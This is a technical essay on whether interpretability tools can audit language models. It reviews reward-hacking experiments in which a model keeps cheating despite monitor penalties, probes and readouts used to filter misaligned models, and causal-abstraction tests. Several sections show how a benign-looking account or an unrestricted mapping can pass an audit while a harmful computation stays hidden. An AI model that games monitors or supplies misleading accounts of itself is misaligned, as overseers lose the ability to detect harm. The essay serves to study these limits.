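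Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested these ideas on a small model that learned to cheat at coding, medical chat and writing biographies. In the coding task, when they penalized whatever a probe or an AI judge flagged, the model still cheated in most runs. The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model can't learn a pattern from random errors.

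Their calculation for the 90% monitor illustrates Nanda's condition. The expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time. If the problems were much harder, honest attempts would earn less and the same monitor might not be enough. Adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, which is consistent with this. In the other two tasks, better designs brought cheating down to its level before training in some cases.

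A commenter on the essay asked a different question, which is whether training on a readout beats using it only as a filter. Suppose a developer trains models without the readout and discards each one that it catches. If 50% of models are aligned, 45% are misaligned and caught, and 5% are misaligned and missed, then the model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

0.05 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 9%.

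By the commenter's reasoning, training on the readout is better only if it produces undetected misaligned models less than 9% of the time. The essay's author replied that a real model has a mixture of tendencies and isn't simply aligned or misaligned. That's true, but the developer still has to decide whether to ship the model. None of these experiments measured the two rates.

Many of Nanda's critics want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a filter, an independent test at the end. Nanda answers that nobody has yet shown that it is good enough for that job, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector. This seems right about current probes, but it is also a reason not to rely on their clean results. Nanda's condition compares how hard two things are to learn, and a more capable model might find both easier, so a readout that was good enough for one model may not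 be good enough for the next.

### Steering, patching and descriptions in words

Causal tools, which change a model's activations and record the effect on its output, give more information than a probe but less than a full account. In patching, a researcher runs the model on one input and replaces some activations with those from another input. In the harmful approval network at n = 777, replacing p, q and r with their values at 776 (all 0) lowers y from 1 to 0, so these units cause the approval. The test gives the same result after the rescaling, because the replacement values come from the rescaled network.

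Steering adds a chosen amount to an activation. At n = 776, adding 1 to p raises y from 0 to 1, and the network approves the payment. After the rescaling, the same addition raises y by 10, so a steering amount saved from the earlier version is as outdated as a frozen probe, although it still pushes the output in the right direction. Neither tool would reveal anything suspicious if the researcher patched between 400 and 500, where all three units are 0.

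Other tools, such as the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used, describe activations in words. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. An auditor reading the descriptions can notice things that nobody had built a probe for.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Dingeto audited an autoencoder released for a 7-billion-parameter model, in which one model describes activations in words and a second reconstructs them from the description. The audit changed one specific claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. Dingeto calls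 that a lower bound, since the test isn't very sensitive. The general topic of the text seems to account for most of the score. In small artificial settings where the truth was known exactly, the two models also developed private codes, in which the second model had learned to rely on false wording. A description in words is easier to read than a probe score, but it is still a learned translation of the activations and can be wrong in its own ways.

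### Matched behavior, different readability

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with known quirks, using seven training methods, and tested several of these tools on them. Depending on the family, a model believed false facts about baking cakes, favored Italian food or kept bringing up submarines in military contexts. Within each family, they tuned the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then looked for the quirks in the models' internals using steering, two methods that translate activations into likely words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

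How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in 96 "student" models trained on the outputs of models with quirks. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise in practice, often made it harder to find than adding it at the end. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference.

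Unlike the rescaled approval network, these models didn't compute identical functions. They behaved alike on the prompts used to match them but may have differed elsewhere, so some of the variation could reflect real differences in computation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reexamined 19 of them and found that some training methods leave traces in the activations. In these models, the traces correlated with how well the tools recovered the quirk. A tool might therefore succeed partly by detecting the training method, and do worse on a model that acquired the same behavior in another way.

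## When an account matches the computation, and when several do

A mechanistic account avoids the weaknesses of a readout only if it is correct, so an auditor needs a way to check it. Researchers can use three standards. An output match means the account predicts the network's outputs. A swap match means it also predicts the outputs after patching, which replaces some activations with those from a run on another input. A weight match means the account follows from the weights, so its description of any unit matches the arithmetic that unit performs.

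The harmful approval network shows why the standard matters. Call its other two units u and v:

u = ReLU(n − 100), v = ReLU(n − 101).

The whole network is then y = 1 − u + v + p − 2q + r. Consider three accounts of it:

- **Correct account:** u and v record whether n is at most 100, and p, q and r record whether n is 777. The network approves if either is true.
- **Threshold account:** p, q and r record whether n is above 776. The network approves if n is at most 100, or if n is above 776 but no higher than 777.
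- **Short account:** u and v record whether n is at most 100, and the network approves if it is. The other units do nothing.

The correct account and the threshold account both predict all 1,000 outputs, so comparing outputs can't tell us which is correct. The short account is wrong only at 777.

### Swapping values between two runs

The usual test for a swap match is the interchange intervention, a form of patching that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define in *Causal Abstraction*. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct simplification of a more detailed system. Applied to the threshold account, the test goes like this:

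1. Pick a variable in the account and the units that supposedly hold it. Here the variable is "is n above 776?" and the units are p, q and r.
2. Pick two inputs, a base (500) and a source (900).
3. Run the account's algorithm on the source, where the variable is "yes". Then run it on the base with the variable forced to "yes". Since 500 is no higher than 777, the algorithm approves.
4. Run the network on the source, where p, q and r are 124, 123 and 122. Then run it on the base with those three values in place. The output is 1 − 400 + 399 + 124 − 246 + 122 = 0, so the network rejects.
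5. Compare the results. They differ, so the account fails on this swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy on outputs. The approval network is small enough to try every pair of base and source, a million in all:

| Account | Units swapped | Outputs predicted | Swaps in agreement |
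|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | either group | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Threshold | p, q, r | 1,000 of 1,000 | 84.9% |
| Short | u, v | 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% |

Swapping shows that the threshold account doesn't match the computation. But the short account scores much higher, even though it leaves out the harmful approval that the threshold account includes. The score is an average, and the short account is wrong only when the base is 777. An auditor who never drew 777 as a base would see a perfect score for the short account.

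Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test on a network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and determines whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and compares the two answers. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each of the two intermediate answers. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap.

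Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units, so researchers apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap some of the resulting numbers, then invert the function to get activations back. Distributed alignment search uses training to find the map that makes the swaps agree best with the algorithm. For a network trained on the shapes task, a simple rotation of the activations was enough to reveal the same algorithm.

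### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organization, describes a test that makes many replacements at once. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries. The procedure then replaces every activation that the explanation allows it to replace. An important activation gets its value from a random input that agrees on the stated information, and an unimportant one gets its value from any random input. If the explanation is right, the model should still do about as well as before:

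share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means the replacements left the loss unchanged.

Under the short account, u and v can come from any input on the same side of 100, and p, q and r from any input at all. The scrubbed network then departs from the original network's decisions on about 1.9 of every 1,000 inputs, compared with 183 for shuffled answers. If each departure counts as a loss of 1, the short account recovers 99% of the loss, so omitting 777 again barely lowers its score.

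Redwood tested the method on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the explanation, the model does this with three attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The explanation recovered 88% of the loss when it included details about how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

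The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time A appears. A simple explanation recovered 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help. After the researchers revised the explanation, largely by letting information through more pathways, it recovered 86%.

One author later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". An explanation that recovers 72% could be mostly right with a few details missing, or it could be useless for any safety purpose. According to another comment from the team, these results led the team to give up interpretability work a few months later.

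### "Everything matters"

In the parentheses experiment, the score fell as the explanation became more specific, because a more specific claim allows more replacements. Evan Hubinger objected that causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation is sufficient, not whether all of it is necessary, so the explanation that the entire model matters for every behavior would pass. For the approval network, this would be the claim that all five activations matter at their exact values. The procedure could then replace activations only with identical ones, and the score would be 100%. By then, Redwood was experimenting with searches for explanations, which it said partly addressed the problem.

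Another remedy is to penalize unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* includes a test of whether a circuit, a subset of a model's parts that supposedly performs some task, is minimal. The study covered six circuits from the research literature. One, which completes documentation for computer code, passed the test. Removing 20% of the connections from two others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

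"Everything matters" is a bad explanation, but it shouldn't cause a false pass. It doesn't describe a benign computation, so under the verdict premise an auditor can't give a clean verdict based on it. The short account is more dangerous because it describes a benign computation and its scores would satisfy most auditors.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

More than one account can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

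They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the activations. A unit's activation is a real number, so there can be several places to draw the line between 0 and 1, and each may give a different gate. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for sets of units that matched them with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

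| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of logic-gate readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuits and readings combined | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and each could be located in more than one place in it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

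As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. If anything, these counts are too low, because the search skipped the denser circuits. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

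Some of this variety is harmless. If a network does the same job twice, it contains two circuits that can each be sufficient, and an account of every unit would include both. The competing gate readings are harder to dismiss, since they describe the same units as doing different things.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

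- The possible inputs can be listed, as they can for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

Roughly, if a layer still contains all the information about the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm, and write back activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The approval network doesn't meet the second assumption, because its five units are all 0 for every amount up to 100. But above 100, u is n − 100, so a map could recover n from u and compute anything from it.

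Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that couldn't do the task. On the shapes task, a complicated map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that isn't the giver. With complicated maps, it matched untrained models with 100% accuracy. It also matched trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that hadn't learned the task.

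The maps had learned the task from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal this kind of false match, although the maps in their other experiments generalized to unseen test data.

### Choosing the account and leaving the model alone

If several accounts of the same model pass the test, selection pressure can act on the choice of account as well as on the model. Suppose an auditor accepts any account that scores at least 95% and then gives a verdict on the computation it describes. The developer of the harmful approval network doesn't need to retrain it, because the short account describes a benign network and scores 99.9% on swaps and 99% on scrubbing. An AI system that earns a reward whenever its accounts lead to clean verdicts could learn to find such accounts without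 intending to deceive.

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and have mostly proposed a few by hand. Even an auditor acting in good faith may test one benign algorithm, get a perfect score, and never try a harmful one that would have scored just as well.

An auditor who requires an account to agree with the model on every input will catch a harmful output, because every account that passes has to include the approval at 777. But that requirement doesn't help when the harm lies in how the model computes its outputs. By the theorem, if some benign algorithm gives the same outputs as the model, an unrestricted map can make the two match perfectly. The auditor could accept accounts from anyone earlier only because a check would catch the wrong ones, and a swap test with unrestricted maps can't be relied on to catch them.

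### Restricting the mappings

The obvious reply is to forbid complicated maps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem decades ago, arguing that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" make the notion trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They think the class should be chosen according to what the explanation is for, especially generalization and prediction.

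Researchers mostly use linear maps, such as rotations, which the 2025 theorem does not cover. The Pythia results suggest that this restriction helps, because linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers who use only linear maps could also miss a harmful variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks store some information this way, though Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

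Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a layer with one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. A linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never does, which makes the property appear to control the output. They prove that such a map exists under fairly mild conditions, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter ones.

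The repaired approval network, where p, q and r still switch on but no longer affect y, gives a small example. Replace the five activations with these five numbers:

z = p − 2q + r, u + p, v, q, r.

This linear map is reversible, and z is 1 on input 777 and 0 on every other input. Swapping z from a run on 777 into a run on 500 changes p to 1. Since u + p has to stay at 400, u drops from 400 to 399, which raises y from 0 to 1, and the network approves. A harmful account in which z makes the network approve 777 agrees with the harmless network on 999,999 of the million possible swaps. The only exception has 777 as both base and source, which is an ordinary run on 777.

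In the 2026 experiments, researchers found the same pattern in language models, using a rotation followed by a general linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a feature for an absurd rule that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one that appeared to represent the carried 1 in two-digit addition. An auditor could easily believe in the carry feature, which earlier researchers had proposed as a plausible part of the model's method. But deleting the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the feature was spurious, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

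### Requiring agreement between accounts

An auditor could instead collect every account that passes the test and call the model clean only if all of them are benign. This would stop the developer from choosing whichever account looks best, but it requires listing the accounts, which Méloux and colleagues could do only for very small networks. With unrestricted maps, nearly every model would also fail, because some objectionable algorithm has the same outputs as the model, and the theorem implies that this algorithm matches too.

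Preferring the simplest account leaves fewer candidates, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments it still left more than one. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more node than another. They raise the possibility of giving up on uniqueness and requiring only that an explanation help people predict and control the model. If its predictions are right on every input, such an explanation is enough to identify harmful outputs, but not harm in the process that produces them.

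### Explanatory faithfulness

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a standard called explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets it to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own, over some distribution of data. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the explanation produce the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a model has only one ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure, which would settle which of several competing accounts is right.

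Comparing activations is better than comparing outputs. If the short account treats p, q and r as 0, its output is wrong at only one input, but its activations are wrong at all 223 inputs from 777 to 999, so an auditor checking activations would be far more likely to notice the error. Requiring the account itself to give the activations also rules out a map that does the computation in place of the network.

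But "closely" allows some error, and a harmful computation could be small enough to fit within it. The definition also covers only the chosen distribution of data. Two accounts can also give identical activations but different descriptions of them. In one, p, q and r might detect the amount 777, while in the other they detect a code for testing the system. Redwood acknowledges a similar limit on causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

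An account that matches a network's weights settles what arithmetic the network does, and in a sense everyone already has one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that researchers can account for everything a network does in terms of its weights and activations, but that doesn't make the network intelligible. A useful account has to be much shorter than the list of weights and still follow from it on every input.

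## Exact accounts of small networks

Everyone already has an exact account of the harmful approval network, consisting of 16 numbers (three for each unit, plus the constant 1) and the rule for combining them. It covers every part of the network on every input, and the auditor gets a new copy after each retraining with no extra work. The same is true of the largest language models, so the coverage and renewal premises are easy to meet, but nobody can reach a verdict just by reading the list.

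To call the approval network clean, an auditor has to know that it approves nothing above 100 dollars. No single one of the 16 numbers shows this, so the auditor has to work it out, a calculation that took seven evaluations. An auditor who had only a language model's billions of weights, and no practical way to reason from them to a verdict, would have to fail every model.

### Deciding what a ReLU network can output

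Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that even simple questions about a network's behavior are hard, in general, to answer from its weights. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. For the approval network, the question could be whether any n from 101 to 999 gives a y of at least 1/2. A proposed input is quick to check (run the network on 777), but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one.

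Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this formula computes a condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

It gives 0 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only values that violate the condition, and 1 otherwise. A network can compute one such term for each condition and add them up. Its output can equal the number of conditions only if some input satisfies them all, so an auditor who could always tell quickly whether the output can get that high could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

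The difficulty is that each ReLU unit can be on or off. With the on/off pattern fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyze, but a network with k units has up to 2^k patterns. The approval network has 32 possible patterns, but only six occur because its units switch on one after another as n rises.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the worst case need not arise in practice. They analyzed 45 networks that a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft could use to choose its advice. Each had 300 ReLU units, and so up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units, but their algorithm could ignore most of the units during its search. It proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. An auditor only needs a method that works on the networks a developer trains. If those networks have some structure,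 knowing it might shorten the work.

### Turning an account into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a way of scoring accounts in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an account to write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and they prove that, for all possible weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then completes a proof that the network is at least that accurate.

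The proof is scored on length and tightness. Length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and tightness is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but a very long proof. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a useless bound. A good account should give a high bound with little arithmetic. The explanation that "everything matters" got a perfect score under causal scrubbing, but as a proof it amounts to running the network on every input, so it scores badly on length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a method for judging any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

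The short account of the approval network, which explains u and v and treats p, q and r as irrelevant, does much worse under this standard. A proof has to allow for the worst those three units could do. They are all 0 up to n = 776, so the proof covers those 777 inputs. From 777 on, if the proof uses only how large each unit can get, p − 2q + r could be anything from −443 to 444, and none of the remaining decisions is certain. The proven accuracy is therefore 77.7%, although the account did almost perfectly on swaps and scrubbing. Adding the fact that the three units cancel from 778 on raises the bound to the true figure of 99.9%.

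Even that figure wouldn't justify a clean verdict, since the remaining 0.1% is the harmful approval. Gross and colleagues measured accuracy, but their method works with any score for the network's outputs. An auditor could give 1 to every acceptable output and 0 to every harmful one, then require a proven average of exactly 1.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no ordinary hidden units, and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had about 8,300 weights, based on the dimensions in the paper. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

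They worked out the mechanism on one network and then confirmed it on the rest. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this account to different degrees. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
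|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that if this kind of network answers correctly on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, with the same largest and last number, it must also answer correctly on the original sequence. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof uses more of the mechanism. The attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group.

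The refinement missing from the fourth row concerns parts of the network that share a variable. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y ranges from 0 to 63. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately shows only that the total is at least −63, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 63 for the second. If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on y, they can move that dependence into the first part before looking for the worst case.

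The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely, so tightness seems to partly measure whether an account is right. But no proof much shorter than the exhaustive one reached the true accuracy, so an audit that required bounds to equal the true accuracy would reject every such proof.

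### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identified noise as the main obstacle. They describe the attention scores well with one simple pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next largest one. However, the network computes these scores by multiplying several tables of weights together, and a shorter proof would simplify each table before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small error. Since nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof has to allow for the worst case, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound useless.

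The researchers could multiply the tables out in full, but that would lengthen the proof. They suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand for why the errors in a network don't build up.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form of the bound for a network with many layers:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + e.

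K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and e is the error in the account of that layer alone. If K = 2 and e = 0.01 for each of 12 layers, the bound on the error after the last layer is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1), or about 41, even if the actual error never gets far above 0.01.

The same study also addressed the need for researchers to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It shows how to turn any crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers at once as sums of learned features, into a proof about its model. The method was tested on language models that write short stories, the main one with 33 million parameters. It gave useful bounds within single layers of hidden units, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model. One source of error is that several features act on the same hidden unit. Training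 the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made the reconstruction of the activations 20% worse. This is progress on one error term in the bound, but the error terms still have to be carried through every later layer.

### Three explanations of networks trained on groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be done one after another and can all be undone. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form a group. Researchers have trained small networks to take two of these rearrangements, x and y, and name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. The networks have one layer of hidden units and usually give the right answer for all 14,400 pairs, which made them a popular test of whether anyone could explain a network completely.

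In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer. They had found that each hidden unit's weights followed a single family of such matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues explained the same networks differently. They found that each unit sorts rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. When the answer lies outside a unit's class, the unit adds support to the answers outside that class. Their experiments intervening on the network supported this explanation.

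Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier explanations described the individual units correctly but did not explain how the units work together. The first treated the ReLU units as a black box. The second allowed many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly, and left out the constants that the network adds to its outputs.

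The missing piece was a set of points that the rearrangements move around, one point for each of the five objects. The network contains several circuits built on such sets. For the set with five points, a circuit's score for a candidate answer z simplifies to

constant − [ReLU(a_g(1) − a_1) + … + ReLU(a_g(5) − a_5)].

Here a_1 to a_5 are numbers that the network has learned, one for each object. The rearrangement g is the difference between z and the right answer, and g(1) is where it sends object 1. If z is right, g moves nothing, so every term is 0. If z is wrong, g moves some objects around a loop. Unless the learned numbers around that loop are all equal, they must increase at some step, so at least one term is positive and the score drops. For example, if a_1 to a_5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and g swaps the first two objects, the wrong answer loses one point.

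The proof is short because the score depends only on g. The right answer wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of an idealized network that follows the account exactly is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones on each pair. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

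Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared the accounts. The class-based explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. With their own account, they proved an average bound of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input pair. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest.

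When they looked at the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit the account. Some had learned numbers that varied within a circuit, and others lacked some of the units the account required. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. Without the proofs, they might have claimed to understand all 100, since every network had the properties the two earlier teams had described.

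Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the class-based explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. A failed proof can mislead in the opposite direction, because a bound of 0% may only mean that somebody turned a decent explanation into a clumsy proof. Such a bound is therefore weak evidence against the explanation, while a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

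The split also matters for the renewal premise. All 100 networks had the same task, design and training procedure, and differed only in their random starting points. An auditor who explained one network and assumed the explanation applied to the rest would have been wrong about many of them.

### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of unexplained networks that do simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it studied seriously has 432, and ARC could not explain it.

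ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy that follows from the weights without running examples. Unlike Gross and colleagues, it doesn't require a proof. ARC calls its understanding full when the explanation leaves no more unexplained coincidences, counted in bits, than training put into the weights.

These three networks read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has ten parameters, reads two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained it by checking each region where the network is linear, much as the seven evaluations do for the approval network. The checks involved about 40 bits of coincidence, and ARC thinks training plausibly supplied that much. The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and has too many regions for this method to count as an explanation, so ARC also used approximate symmetries.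 The number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. ARC also built a network by hand on the same principle. The handmade network was right 99% of the time, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to the handmade ones. ARC also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grow as the units get more complicated.

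One reader took up the challenge in *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a comment on ARC's post, and described four units with a formula that fitted their activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce the behavior and called the account far from complete. In the same thread, another reader found that removing almost any unit badly hurt the network's accuracy. This reader's best description used a separate linear formula for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy. Neither reader got as far as estimating the network's accuracy from its weights.

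Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to explain. The networks that find the largest of four numbers are about 19 times the size of the one ARC could not explain, but they rely almost entirely on a single simple mechanism, and their proofs tolerate some slack. Still, Llama 3 8B, the language model in the harmfulness probe experiment, has more than 18 million times as many parameters as ARC's unexplained network. ARC adds that language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so anyone who fully understood such a model would presumably also understand how a network can do them.

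Results for larger networks are weaker. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified bounds only for single layers of language models on inputs close to a given sentence, because their verifiers don't yet scale to a full model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives estimates without proof for networks with random weights.

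### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems now write formal proofs well enough that writing them may soon stop being the problem. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved every statement it was given about several pieces of ordinary software, including all 318 for one software library, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. The proof checker Coq accepted or rejected each proof.

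Other researchers have begun to apply such tools to neural networks. For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol agent derived theorems about attention, and another proof checker, Lean, verified them. These theorems concern attention in general and don't describe any particular trained network. *TorchLean* (2026) lets users define, run and verify a network inside Lean, including the rounding of its arithmetic. Without this, an exact account could fail, because a proof about an idealized network doesn't necessarily hold for the program that a developer runs.

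These tools would help most with networks that have a short proof nobody has had time to write. AI systems can also write proofs far longer than any person would read, provided a checker can process them. But if Gross and colleagues are right that the errors in many networks stay small without any short explanation, a better prover won't find short proofs for those networks.

The weights may also hide their structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, in which any program can be rewritten so that no one with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code except the program's output for each input. If training produced weights like that, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to watch the training process and record each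 new structure as it forms, which is close to Hubinger's idea of understanding the changes that training makes. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the kind of structure it wants to record.

Obfuscation alone wouldn't produce a false pass, since an auditor who can't explain a model has to fail it. But under that rule, auditors today would fail nearly every model, and few developers would keep submitting models to such an audit.

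## Accounts that leave part of the model unexplained

Any audit that developers are likely to use has to rely on an incomplete account of the model. Accounts of language models already fail the first half of the coverage premise, which requires explaining every part of the model. The computation left unexplained is the account's remainder, and it can include harmful computation.

### Features and reconstruction error

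A language model represents more concepts than it has hidden units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations h at some point in the model as a sum:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + e.

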